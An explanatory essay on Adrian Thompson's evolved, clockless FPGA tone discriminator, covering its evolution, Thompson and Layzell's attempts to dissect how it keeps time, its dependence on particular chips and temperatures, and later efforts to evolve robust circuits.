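No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The highest-scoring one had an output stuck at 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise in the measurement. Rank selection still gave it the share of offspring allotted to first place, so at first the population was probably converging on the descendants of circuits that had scored well by chance.

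By generation 1,100, the best circuit handled the 1 kHz tone almost perfectly. An engineer would probably have kept that behaviour and worked on the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, however, that behaviour had disappeared, and the best circuit handled both tones untidily. The scoring helps to explain this. A circuit that still copies the 10 kHz tone cannot score much more than half the maximum, however well it handles the 1 kHz tone, so a messy circuit will beat it if its average outputs for the two tones are further apart.

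The output for 1 kHz had switched from high to low by generation 2,800, which was possible because the formula used an absolute value. A gradual reversal would have passed through a score of zero, so the switch presumably happened in a single step, perhaps through a mutation that inverted the output.

The output looks perfect in the photograph from generation 3,500, but it still had rare spikes, which did not disappear until about generation 4,100. A brief spike hardly alters an average taken over half a second, so there was little selection against it. Thompson ran the algorithm to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took that generation's best circuit as his final one. When the input changed from one tone to the other, the circuit's output switched cleanly, with no delay that he could see.

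Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling, says that by generation 1,400 the chip's success rate in identifying either tone had risen above 50 per cent. Thompson did not measure a success rate. The figure also makes the progress look much smaller than it was, because a circuit that guessed between two equally common tones would be right 50 per cent of the time.

### Gates that were not doing logic

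At generation 220 the output copied the input but added small, very fast voltage oscillations whenever the wave was high. These oscillations were just below the normal level for a logical 1 and faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so they appeared on the oscilloscope as a thick, blurred line. By generation 2,550 the waveforms, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

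The cells are in fact strong amplifiers, and they act as logic gates only if each one can settle at 0 or 1 before its input changes again. A feedback loop without a clock breaks that condition. For example, an inverter is a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. If its output is connected to its own input, logic requires the output to be both 0 and 1, which is a contradiction. A real inverter connected this way may settle at a voltage in between, where it acts as an amplifier, and a longer loop of inverters may oscillate. The result depends on the exact delays and voltages, so logic alone cannot predict it.

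Thompson's circuit was full of feedback loops. He had provided no clock and put no limit on feedback, and the score depended only on the output voltage, so the cells did not have to output only 0s and 1s. He therefore described the circuit as a network of amplifiers whose voltages vary continuously over time, rather than as a digital system.

The evidence for this was indirect. The final circuit's output was cleanly digital because the score rewarded steady high and low voltages, so it did not show what was happening inside. Thompson inferred from the odd waveforms of the circuit's ancestors that the richer behaviour was "likely to be internally present". He had good grounds for this inference but had not measured the internal behaviour.

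### The case for unconstrained evolution

Thompson told Taubes, "I allow evolution to write all the design rules." He argues that conventional design rules spare people calculations that a genetic algorithm never makes. An algorithm that tests real chips therefore does not need those rules, and keeping them would rule out circuits that might be better.

Thompson and his colleagues had already tried relaxing the design rules on a wheeled robot called Mr Chips, which had to stay away from walls using two sonars. A conventional design would use timers to measure the echoes, a central controller to calculate each wheel's speed, and further circuits to turn the speeds into motor pulses. They pointed out that evolving such a controller in hardware had no benefit, since a fully clocked circuit does exactly what the same design would do in software.

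They therefore let the genotype determine the clock's speed and whether each signal had to wait for the clock. The robot practised with its wheels spinning in the air while a computer simulated the room. After 35 generations it avoided walls well, even in the real room. The controller took in raw echoes and drove the motors directly, with 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops. This was strong evidence that relaxing the timing rules could save parts, though the task was simple and the circuit still had a clock.

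The tone discriminator had no clock, which made it a harder test of the same idea. Thompson and colleagues had listed three ways to get slow behaviour out of fast electronics. A designer can supply an external signal such as a clock, add large components that charge slowly, or somehow arrange the fast parts to produce a slow rhythm together. They had tried the third way only in simulation, and in 1996 Thompson showed it could work on a real chip.

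Thompson traced the idea back to the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in 1949, which produced complicated behaviour from very few parts by letting them interact freely. He also cited Carver Mead, who designed analogue chips around what silicon does naturally instead of forcing it to carry out functions chosen in advance. Walter and Mead still had to think of a design, whereas Thompson left that to the genetic algorithm.

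Others found the work hard to repeat because Xilinx soon stopped making the chip. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, returned to the method after other people had worked out what the bits did in a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. Using 96 of its logic blocks and no clock, they evolved one circuit whose output voltage swung widely and another that pulsed at a chosen frequency, though the frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. They did not try to tell tones apart, but their results suggest that unclocked circuits can be evolved on chips other than Thompson's.

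### What Thompson claimed

Thompson's two main claims were that his circuit used very little silicon and that it exploited physical behaviour that conventional designs suppress. He thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same problem, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The magazines printed bolder figures. Davidson wrote that the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. Taubes quotes Thompson as saying that a human design would need 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or at least a clock. The clock matters to this comparison because Thompson had taken it away himself. He observed that a circuit this small could do the job, but his paper contains no rival circuit built by an engineer under the same restrictions, so the size of the difference is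 an estimate.

Retellings also differ on the number of cells. Thompson could hold 68 of the 100 cells at constant values without affecting the behaviour, which leaves 32. Damn Interesting gives 37. The extra five probably come from Davidson's article, which says that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no wired route to the output but still mattered. These five are the grey cells, which Thompson's diagram of the working part of the circuit already includes. Taubes also counts them among the 32.

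Whitley and colleagues write that the circuit used 100 of 24,000 available logic gates. The chip has 4,096 cells, and 24,000 is probably an estimate of how many simple gates those cells could replace. Damn Interesting instead understates the chip's size, describing the whole chip as ten cells by ten. Some accounts also confuse the tone discriminator with a circuit that could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart, which came from a follow-up experiment that is not in the 1996 paper.

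Thompson spent several pages of the paper trying to find out which parts of the circuit matter. Unlike de Garis, he did not treat ignorance of how a circuit works as an advantage. The paper contains no warning about dangerous machines. His concern was that evolution could fit a circuit too closely to one piece of silicon and one range of temperatures. To prevent this, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, under different conditions. He wrote that if unconstrained evolution became practical, "the pay-offs will be great".

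## What dissection of the circuit explained and what it left unexplained

Thompson began analysing the tone discriminator in the paper where he first reported it. He wanted to know which of the 100 cells mattered, but the wiring diagram helped little because it was full of feedback loops and had no visible modules. The lack of modules didn't surprise him, because nothing in the genotype favoured them.

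### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson began by tracing every route, through wires or through the cells' functions, by which a signal could reach the output. He counted a cell's input even if the cell's function logically ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how such cells behave in feedback loops without a clock. Even with these inputs counted, only about half of the cells and wires had a route to the output.

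A cell with a route to the output doesn't necessarily do anything useful, so Thompson wrote a program to test the cells on the chip. It picked a cell at random, clamped it by fixing its output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness. If the fitness had dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, so the clamps accumulated. Wires that only crossed a clamped cell kept working.

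Each cell in the top-left corner had so little influence that the program measured no difference when it clamped one, even though its tests were longer than those used during evolution. But once it had clamped all of them, the circuit performed noticeably worse. Thompson checked these cells by hand, adding a clamp and then watching the oscilloscope for several minutes in case a rare spike appeared.

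This procedure left the 32 cells that Thompson counted as the working circuit. A random search like this may miss a smaller set because the result can depend on the order in which it tries the cells, though Thompson ran it several times. He thought the number might be low because genetic algorithms like his tend to favour genotypes that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

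### The grey cells

Tracing showed no wired path from the grey cells' functions to the output, yet clamping these cells made the circuit perform worse. In the top-left corner the effect was small, either a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay in the output's response to a change of tone.

A grey cell at the bottom right mattered far more. Clamping it fixed only the output of the cell's own function and did not affect the two working connections that passed through the cell. None of the four neighbouring cells used that output as an input. Thompson said "It doesn't go anywhere", but the circuit worked very badly when it was clamped.

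Thompson supposed that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wires. He suggested that the cells might interact through their shared power wiring, since one cell's activity can slightly disturb the voltage that the next cell receives. He also suggested electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage in one conductor affects another nearby. He had not measured either effect. Both suggestions concerned only the grey cells and did not explain how such fast components could time such a slow wave.

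Electromagnetic coupling nevertheless became the standard explanation in retellings. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, still gives it as the way the evolved circuit worked. Thompson and Paul Layzell had published a much more detailed account almost twenty years earlier.

### Why analyse a circuit that already works?

Before the two men published their joint study, Layzell wrote in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) that nobody yet knew precisely how the tone discriminator worked. His new circuit board let experimenters measure circuits evolved from separate components, but test equipment still couldn't reach the individual elements inside an FPGA.

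In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell (1999) returned to the original circuit, which they called probably the most bizarre and mysterious yet evolved without constraints. They hoped to learn from it, but they also had a practical reason to study it, because evolution had tested each candidate for only five seconds and an engineer may need a circuit to work for years.

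Heat, electrical noise and ageing can all change a circuit over such a period. Thompson and Layzell also worried about a fault that needs no outside cause. Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different behaviour, perhaps for good. If the switch usually comes after an hour, a five-second test will almost never catch it, so selection cannot eliminate it.

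They argued that even an incomplete analysis could help with this. If engineers know how a circuit might fail, they can surround it with a simpler system that detects the failure and resets the circuit to a safe state. They may be able to formally verify the simpler system even if they can't verify the circuit itself.

Engineers usually explain a machine by functional decomposition, which means giving the function of each part and showing how the functions combine. This might not work for an evolved circuit, which may have no parts that can be described this way. Thompson and Layzell therefore proposed replacing the general demand for understanding with more exact questions, such as whether the circuit's behaviour could change after a long period of normal operation. The mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time, can address such questions without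 assigning a function to each part.

### The methods

A circuit's normal inputs and outputs reveal little about its mechanism, because selection has already made them fit the specification. The analyst has to look inside or create abnormal conditions. Thompson and Layzell listed these methods:

- changing the input, temperature or supply voltage, replacing parts of the circuit, and measuring or injecting signals at internal points;
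- applying mathematics to whichever parts of the circuit are simple enough;
- simulating the circuit, which at least shows how far it depends on physical details that the simulator leaves out;
- rebuilding it from other components that are easier to measure;
- monitoring its power consumption, which in this type of chip depends on how fast the internal voltages are changing;
- picking up its electromagnetic emissions with a tuned radio receiver;
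- examining its ancestors, since a mechanism may be easier to recognise when it first appears than after generations of refinement;
- comparing it with slightly different, equally good circuits in the same population.

Measuring the circuit can disturb it. To observe a signal inside the chip, the experimenter often has to connect it to an external pin, and the added connection changes the electrical conditions at the point being measured. A finding is therefore more convincing when several imperfect methods agree on it than when it rests on only one.

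### Parts A, B and C

Thompson and Layzell began by assuming that every cell acted as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was doubtful. They had some reason to try it, because when they gradually raised the input from 1 kHz to 10 kHz, the output switched between low and high without passing through intermediate voltages, and spent more time high as the frequency rose. So they drew the circuit as a logic diagram and labelled three regions A, B and C.

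Parts A and B contained feedback loops that broke the rules of digital design. But they also contained many gates in which one input can make the others irrelevant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Suppose a loop consists of an AND gate and an inverter, and the gate's second input comes from outside the loop. While that input is 1, the signal is inverted each time it goes round, so the loop can oscillate. When that input becomes 0, the gate's output stays at 0 and the oscillation stops.

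In the tone discriminator, a high input triggered a cascade of such gates that broke every loop in A and B. The diagram implied that all the gates in both parts would reach fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and keep them until the input went low again.

Part C was built around a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While B was static, the multiplexer selected its own output, which came back to it after about 9 nanoseconds. The signal went through an even number of inversions on the way, so it returned unchanged, and the loop could store a 0 or a 1. The circuit's output came from this loop, so it kept its previous value while the input was high.

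Thompson and Layzell then sent in single high pulses, which the circuit had never been tested on during its evolution. A short pulse lasted 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone, and a long pulse lasted 500 microseconds, half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone. One short pulse switched the output to high, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse switched it back to low.

| Stage | Parts A and B | Part C and the output |
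|---|---|---|
| Input goes high | reach fixed values within 20 nanoseconds | keep the previous answer |
| Rest of the pulse | no activity | keep the previous answer |
| Input goes low | loops start up again | may oscillate briefly |
| 200 nanoseconds later | loops can still be oscillating | steady high after a short pulse, steady low after a long one |

The circuit measures how long the input stays high, not strictly its frequency. The length of the low periods made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side was enough to mark off a pulse.

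This accounts for the flickering at frequencies between the two tones. In 1996 Thompson had found that the output was steadily high above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz. At those frequencies the high half of each cycle lasts about 111 and 313 microseconds. After a pulse of intermediate length the output could be either high or low, and the circuit set it again at the end of every pulse.

It also suggests how the circuit would respond to an input that the fitness test never included. A 1 kHz wave that is high for only 50 microseconds per cycle should get the same answer as the 10 kHz tone. The fitness test didn't penalize this because its tones were always high for half of each cycle, so frequency determined pulse length.

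### The missing clock

These findings made the circuit more puzzling. The loops in A and B settled within 20 nanoseconds, but the input then stayed high for about 2,500 times as long for one tone and 25,000 times as long for the other. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output somehow reflected how long the input had been high. Thompson and Layzell called this astonishing and checked it in several ways.

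They first looked for activity that the logic diagram did not show. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed many internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Sometimes this changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still told pulses apart. None of these signals was active during the pulse.

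Very short pulses, or glitches, might still have been circulating and fading out before they reached the pin. So Thompson and Layzell designed a detector that fitted into two of the chip's cells. They expected it to respond to any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds. It found no activity in any of the loops during a pulse.

They then tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. A simulation in PSPICE, a program for modelling electronic circuits, confirmed that the circuit came to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds. But the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones, although they tried many delays and stray capacitances. They also built a copy from separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA forms its gates and the relative delays between them. The copy was also inactive during the pulse, and it didn't work either. These failures indicated that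 the timing depended on some property of the FPGA that neither version had captured.

Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the evolutionary record. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all had a low output during a pulse and afterwards oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details that should have been irrelevant, such as where a cell took in a signal that its function ignored.

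The mutations had not changed the loops, so a glitch circulating in them was unlikely to explain the new ability. The comparison also justified Thompson's caution in 1996, when he refused to discard inputs merely because they were logically irrelevant.

Together, these results are strong evidence against hidden circulating signals. They also rule out the mechanism behind Thompson's earlier simulated oscillator, which combined fast rhythms into a slow one, because there were no fast rhythms during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell also ruled out metastability, in which a circuit with two stable states hovers between them before settling, and the possibility that the chip's own heat was acting as a timer. They didn't describe the tests for either.

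### A capacitor nobody put there

Thompson and Layzell could explain the stage after the pulse well, and they reproduced it in simulation. When the input goes low, the loops in part A start oscillating in one of two ways, much as the ancestor's output did. The difference shows up within the first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C turn it into a steady high or low output.

They didn't know what made part A start differently after a long pulse. Their guess was that some unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. Parasitic capacitance is the ability of neighbouring pieces of metal and silicon to store a little charge, although nobody intended them to act as a capacitor. If such a capacitor charges through a resistance, its voltage after time t is:

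V(t) = V<sub>max</sub> × (1 − e<sup>−t/RC</sup>)

Here V<sub>max</sub> is the voltage the capacitor would eventually reach, R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. If RC were 150 microseconds, a value chosen only for illustration, the capacitor would reach 28 per cent of its final voltage during the short pulse and 96 per cent during the long one. That difference could persist without any gate switching and could push a sensitive loop into one pattern of oscillation or the other once the input went low.

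With a tiny capacitance of a tenth of a picofarad, this would take a resistance of 1.5 billion ohms. The current would be more like a leak than a flow along any path the chip's designers had provided. If the guess is right, evolution produced a substitute for the external resistor and capacitor that Thompson had chosen not to supply.

The guess fits the absence of activity and the failure of both copies. It would also fit the effect of temperature, which shifted the frequencies the circuit could separate. But another slow physical effect peculiar to the chip might fit just as well. Thompson and Layzell had not located the capacitance or measured its charge, and they wrote that they could not yet be sure.

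### What the grey cells were doing

The grey cells were easier to explain than the timing. Parts B and C depend on the first moments of part A's oscillation, so a signal that arrives slightly early or late can change the result. Thompson and Layzell found that the delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial. Every grey cell was next to one of these signal paths or formed part of one. Varying the delays in their simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

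They concluded that the grey cells fine-tune the delays. The cells' positions and the simulation both support this, but neither shows exactly how a cell changes the delay of a signal that passes beside it. Electromagnetic coupling could still be the mechanism. It would then explain only a fine adjustment to the circuit, much less than it does in the popular story, and how the circuit measures the pulse would remain unexplained.

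### Did the circuit have parts with functions?

Dissection partly explained how the circuit works. Part A produces an oscillation that depends on the length of the pulse, B and C convert it into an answer, and the loop in C stores that answer until the next pulse ends. This is more structure than Thompson's wiring diagram suggested, and more than his team had found in the simulated oscillator.

Functional decomposition, as Thompson and Layzell define it, requires more than a rough division of labour. The parts should interact mainly through their functions, so that how each one works makes little difference to the others. An engineer can usually replace one clock with another that runs at the same speed, but couldn't safely replace part A with another pair of oscillations, because B and C depend on its exact waveform and on delays of a few nanoseconds. Immediately after a pulse, the brief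 activity in C also interacts with the activity in A and B. Thompson and Layzell couldn't trace the most important function, measuring time, to any particular cell.

Dissection produced an explanation that has some familiar parts but lacks a central one. Inman Harvey's remark to Taubes that nobody can analyse how evolved robots work was too pessimistic if applied to this circuit. Still, the circuit had only 32 working cells, and two specialists needed a wide range of methods to explain this much of it.

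### A guarantee without a full explanation

Thompson and Layzell were able to answer their question about long-term behaviour. They concluded that an unusual pattern of oscillation was highly unlikely to develop over hours and make the circuit misbehave. Every time the input goes high, the whole circuit returns to a stable logical state, which stops any such pattern. This happens 1,000 times a second with one tone and 10,000 times a second with the other.

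The analysts reasoned much as designers do about an ordinary digital chip. The evolved circuit did not have to follow the rules of digital design, but it happened to follow them while its input was high. The analysts could therefore use ordinary logic for that half of each cycle and draw a conclusion about periods much longer than any test.

Whatever the unidentified timing element retained from one pulse apparently had little or no effect on the measurement of the next. The element changes over tens or hundreds of microseconds, so breaking the loops in 20 nanoseconds doesn't reset it, and small errors could accumulate if it carried something over between pulses. The experiments with single pulses make this unlikely, because the circuit could measure a new pulse after only 200 nanoseconds of low input, and longer gaps made no difference.

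However, the guarantee depends on an input that keeps going high, so it doesn't cover long periods when the input stays low. It also doesn't cover ageing. If the timer is a stray capacitance that hasn't been located, nobody can calculate how much it will change in ten years.

The analysis also didn't show that the circuit would meet its whole specification under all permitted conditions. Thompson and Layzell established something narrower, the reset, and could do so without knowing what kept time because their evidence came from the logic of the loops and from direct measurements.

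### Has anyone found the timer since?

Thompson and Layzell wrote in 1999, "We still do not understand fully how it works", and no later study appears to have identified the timing element. The measurements became harder to continue when production of the XC6216 ended. Whitley and colleagues revived the method on a newer chip in 2021, but they were still working on a new tone discriminator. They wrote that the field needed a theoretical understanding of why evolved circuits depend so closely on their surroundings.

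*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a new tone discriminator, evolved on the Lattice iCE40. The experimenters could reconfigure their chip more than 130 times as often as in previous approaches, which should make it easier to repeat runs and compare many circuits. But this is a different circuit on a different chip from Thompson's, so even a complete explanation of it would be only indirect evidence about his.

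*Evolution in Materio* describes a loose parallel, a device evolved in a liquid crystal display that responded differently to square waves of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, and the successful device's output was unstable. The experimenters assumed that capacitance inside the display, combined with resistance, produced this behaviour. When they reloaded a successful configuration, it no longer worked, although the behaviour returned if they let the population evolve for another two or three generations. The experiment makes it more plausible that evolution can find a timer in the stray electrical properties of a material, but the experimenters had assumed the mechanism, as Thompson and Layzell had guessed at theirs.

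Layzell met the same difficulty in later work. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and Jon Bird evolved a set of oscillators and reported in 2002 that it was difficult to establish exactly how the circuits worked, even when they had solved the task as intended.

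## Making evolved circuits work on other chips and in other conditions

An engineer can use a part without knowing how it works, as long as it keeps working across the expected range of temperatures and supply voltages, and other copies behave like the first. This kind of control is easier to test than understanding, and Thompson tested it in the paper that introduced the tone discriminator.

### Moving the circuit

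After the last generation, Thompson loaded the whole population into a completely different block of 100 cells on the same chip. The cells there have the same design, but no two pieces of silicon have exactly the same delays and capacitances. The circuit that had been best in the original block lost about 7 per cent of its fitness.

A perfect gap of 5 volts between the average outputs for the two tones would therefore have shrunk to about 4.65 volts. If the output was still always 0 or 5 volts, it was wrong about 7 per cent of the time for one tone, or about 3.5 per cent for each if the errors were split evenly. That is far too often for decoding data from a telephone line, but the output was still correct most of the time.

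Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position. Thompson let evolution continue, and 100 generations later, after about seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly there. Both times, the population included a circuit that worked better after the move than the previous best one did, presumably because its circuits differed in details that hardly affected the score in one place but mattered more in the other.

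The original circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical XC6216. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* makes the stronger claim that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. The tests support this only in part, because a circuit that relied entirely on such peculiarities would have lost much more than 7 per cent when it was moved.

### Warmer and colder

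During evolution the temperature of the chip's case was 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. Thompson later warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have been a steady 0, sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

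These faults show roughly how fast the circuit's timing drifted. At 43.0 °C, the boundary above which the output stayed high must have risen from 4.5 kHz to slightly over 10.4 kHz, the frequency of the faster tone, more than doubling in 12 degrees. In the cold, the lower boundary fell from 1.6 kHz to just under 1.04 kHz. Both shifts correspond to a doubling every 10 to 12 degrees. Leakage currents in silicon grow at about that rate, which fits the suspected stray capacitance.

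Ordinary commercial chips have to work from about 0 to 70 °C. If the drift continued at the same rate over that range, the boundaries would move by a factor of 50 or more, but the two tones are only a factor of ten apart. A circuit that kept time this way could not meet that specification unless something else in it drifted in the opposite direction to compensate.

Even so, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* exaggerates when it describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. The circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more. Outside that range its performance deteriorated gradually, whereas a conventional digital chip usually shows no change until it nears its limit and then fails abruptly.

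### Why narrow tests produce narrow circuits

Suppose two circuits score equally well in the original corner, but only one depends on a capacitance peculiar to that corner. The genetic algorithm will not favour either. If the dependent circuit scores slightly higher, the algorithm will favour it, however badly it would do elsewhere. Portability never affected the score, so the winning circuit could be portable only by luck.

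An evolved circuit can depend on conditions well beyond the chip. After an oscillator they were evolving turned out to be a radio receiver, Bird and Layzell concluded that exploitable characteristics "are present in the entire evolutionary environment" (quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

Simulation can cause the same problem. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator that always assumed a temperature of 27 °C, so nothing favoured circuits that would work at other temperatures. Many of the circuits were also impossible to build, because the simulator had allowed extremely high currents.

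Gordon and Bentley describe two remedies. Experimenters can restrict the search to a kind of circuit they already know to be reliable, or they can vary the tests so that reliable circuits evolve without anyone specifying what makes them reliable. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, used the first approach to evolve circuits for a simple programmable chip. They banned feedback so that no circuit could depend on the exact timing of its gates, and a design that worked in their simulator would also work on any chip of that type. The same ban would have excluded the tone discriminator, which used feedback.

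### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson preferred to vary the tests. He proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips, taken from separate manufacturing batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Small electric heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary too. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it performed under all the conditions. The chips could work in parallel, so this wouldn't slow evolution down. Thompson admitted that success was not certain, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

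For a 1998 experiment described by Gordon and Bentley, Thompson first listed what had affected the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He set a permitted range for each and called these ranges an operational envelope. He then evolved the tone discriminator's final population further on five chips held at the limits of this envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

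This is good evidence that varied testing helps, and the method didn't require anyone to know what kept time in the original circuit. However, "a level of robustness" is weaker than a guarantee. Testing at the limits also assumes that a circuit that works at both ends of a range will work in between. That assumption is reasonable for a smooth drift like the one Thompson measured, but less so for a feedback circuit that might switch to another pattern of oscillation at some intermediate voltage.

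Varied testing has failed when the test cases had less in common. Gordon and Bentley report that Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only some of the possible inputs as tests. The circuits did not work for the other inputs, even when the experimenters drew a new random set of tests in every generation. Some acceptable square-root circuits did evolve when the missing tests concerned only the least important digits.

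A chip at 30 °C behaves much like the same chip at 32 °C, so testing it at one temperature gives some evidence of how it will behave at the other. But a circuit can multiply 3 by 5 correctly and still get 3 by 6 wrong. Testing under varied physical conditions therefore does little to help when a circuit has too many inputs to test.

### The experiment with an optional clock

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tested circuits across an operational envelope and added a 6 MHz oscillator signal that the evolving circuits could use or ignore. The signal ticks 300 times during the high half of a 10 kHz wave and 3,000 times during that of a 1 kHz wave. It doesn't speed up when the FPGA gets warm.

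According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used the clock. The researchers then ran the design in a digital simulator, and it behaved exactly as it had on the chip. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation. The new circuit operated within the rules of digital logic, although nothing in the experiment required this.

The robust circuit apparently lacked the most remarkable feature of the first one, which used some physical property of the silicon to keep time. A digital simulator could reproduce the robust circuit's behaviour, so it can't have depended on effects that the simulator left out. But it had the main advantage of digital design, which is that small differences between chips don't matter. It was also easier to study, because an analyst could observe any signal in the simulation without disturbing the circuit.

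The circuit still didn't look like an engineer's work, because in simulation it produced many transient signals, which a human designer would normally keep from having any effect. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are digital, and therefore robust, but outside the range of digital designs that people explore. If he was right, testing on different chips and in different conditions stops evolution from exploiting the quirks of one chip but still lets it connect logic gates in unfamiliar ways.

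The experiment added a clock and varied the tests at the same time, though. Without a run that had the clock but no varied tests, one can't tell how much of the digital behaviour came from the demand for robustness. Evolution might have used the clock anyway, because it makes timing so much easier. The 1998 result also suggests that some robustness is possible without a new clock.

### Evolving again when conditions change

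Another remedy is to repeat the search whenever the circuit stops working. Thompson had done this in the new corner, where 100 extra generations restored performance. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) explains that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was interested because spacecraft electronics have to survive heat and radiation for years. The magazine Tech Briefs describes a simulation from the same laboratory in which an AND gate evolved for 27 °C deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C. Further evolution at 180 °C brought its behaviour close to correct.

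Tuning each chip separately can even be an advantage. Gordon and Bentley mention filters for mobile phones in which a genetic algorithm corrected for small manufacturing differences, so the makers could use cheaper components and throw fewer away. People had designed the circuit, and the genetic algorithm only adjusted it.

But repair by evolution needs a fitness test that can run wherever the circuit is, and something else has to do the circuit's job while evolution runs. Most candidates will also be worse than the circuit they are meant to replace. Adrian Stoica's group at the laboratory accepted that critical spacecraft controls could not realistically evolve in flight, because there was no good way to validate circuits evolved during a mission. The group concentrated on sensors, where a bad candidate does less harm.

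Evolved circuits may tolerate some faults without any special testing. Selection tends to favour genotypes whose mutants also score well, so a hardware fault that has the same effect as a mutation is often harmless. Thompson and colleagues found that the controller of the robot Mr Chips still worked when any single bit of its memory was stuck at 0 or 1. Heat is different because it changes every cell at once, which no single mutation does.

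### Robot controllers on a transistor array

The most ambitious later test used a chip built for this kind of research. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), by Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, describes controllers evolved on an array from Heidelberg University that had 256 configurable transistors in place of logic cells. The genotype's 6,144 bits set the transistors' dimensions and connections.

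The controllers steered a small wheeled robot with a poor camera. They evolved first to avoid obstacles, then to find a red and black target in an empty arena, and finally to find it among obstacles that hid it from more than half of the arena. Each candidate ran on the real chip, but the chip was connected to a simulated robot because testing every candidate on a real robot would have taken too long.

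Each candidate usually had six trials from different starting positions, with noise in the sensors and motors. For the obstacle course, the researchers also varied the obstacles' positions by up to 3 cm and their colours by up to 20 per cent. They ranked a candidate's scores from best to worst and combined them like this:

F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) × (1 × f<sub>1</sub> + 2 × f<sub>2</sub> + … + N × f<sub>N</sub>)

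Here N is the number of trials, f<sub>1</sub> is the best score and f<sub>N</sub> the worst. With six trials, the worst score counts six times as much as the best. A robot that scored 1 in five trials and 0 in the sixth would average 0.83 but have an F of only 0.71. Selection therefore favoured controllers that never did badly over those that usually did very well but sometimes failed.

All ten evolutionary runs succeeded at all three stages. The researchers tested one obstacle-avoiding controller ten times on the real robot, and it achieved 95.1 per cent of its simulated fitness. It lost some speed where the floor wasn't flat.

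This shows that an unconventional analogue circuit can work in conditions that differ somewhat from those in its tests. It doesn't show that the circuit would work on another chip, since the same chip controlled both the simulated robot and the real one. Garvie and colleagues addressed that problem separately by evolving circuits to work in several areas of the array, which applies Thompson's remedy within a single chip.

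The simulation also depended on lessons from earlier failures. In preliminary trials, the real robot missed landmarks because its video arrived 600 milliseconds late. It also stood still when a controller commanded low speeds, and its front sensors read far too low. The researchers added all three defects to the simulator and evolved the controllers there. To do this, they had to find out how the real robot differed from the simulated one, but they didn't need to understand the circuits.

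### Back to commercial chips

Few laboratories could repeat such work. Garvie and colleagues note that most research transistor arrays were over ten years old and relied on outdated software. Whitley and colleagues attribute the field's decline more to the loss of Thompson's chip than to the reasons researchers often gave, which were long test times and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

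In 2021 they tested both a designed oscillator and an evolved one on several iCE40 chips. The designed oscillator, built by hand without a clock, ran at between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then loaded a pulse oscillator that had evolved on one chip onto three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original.

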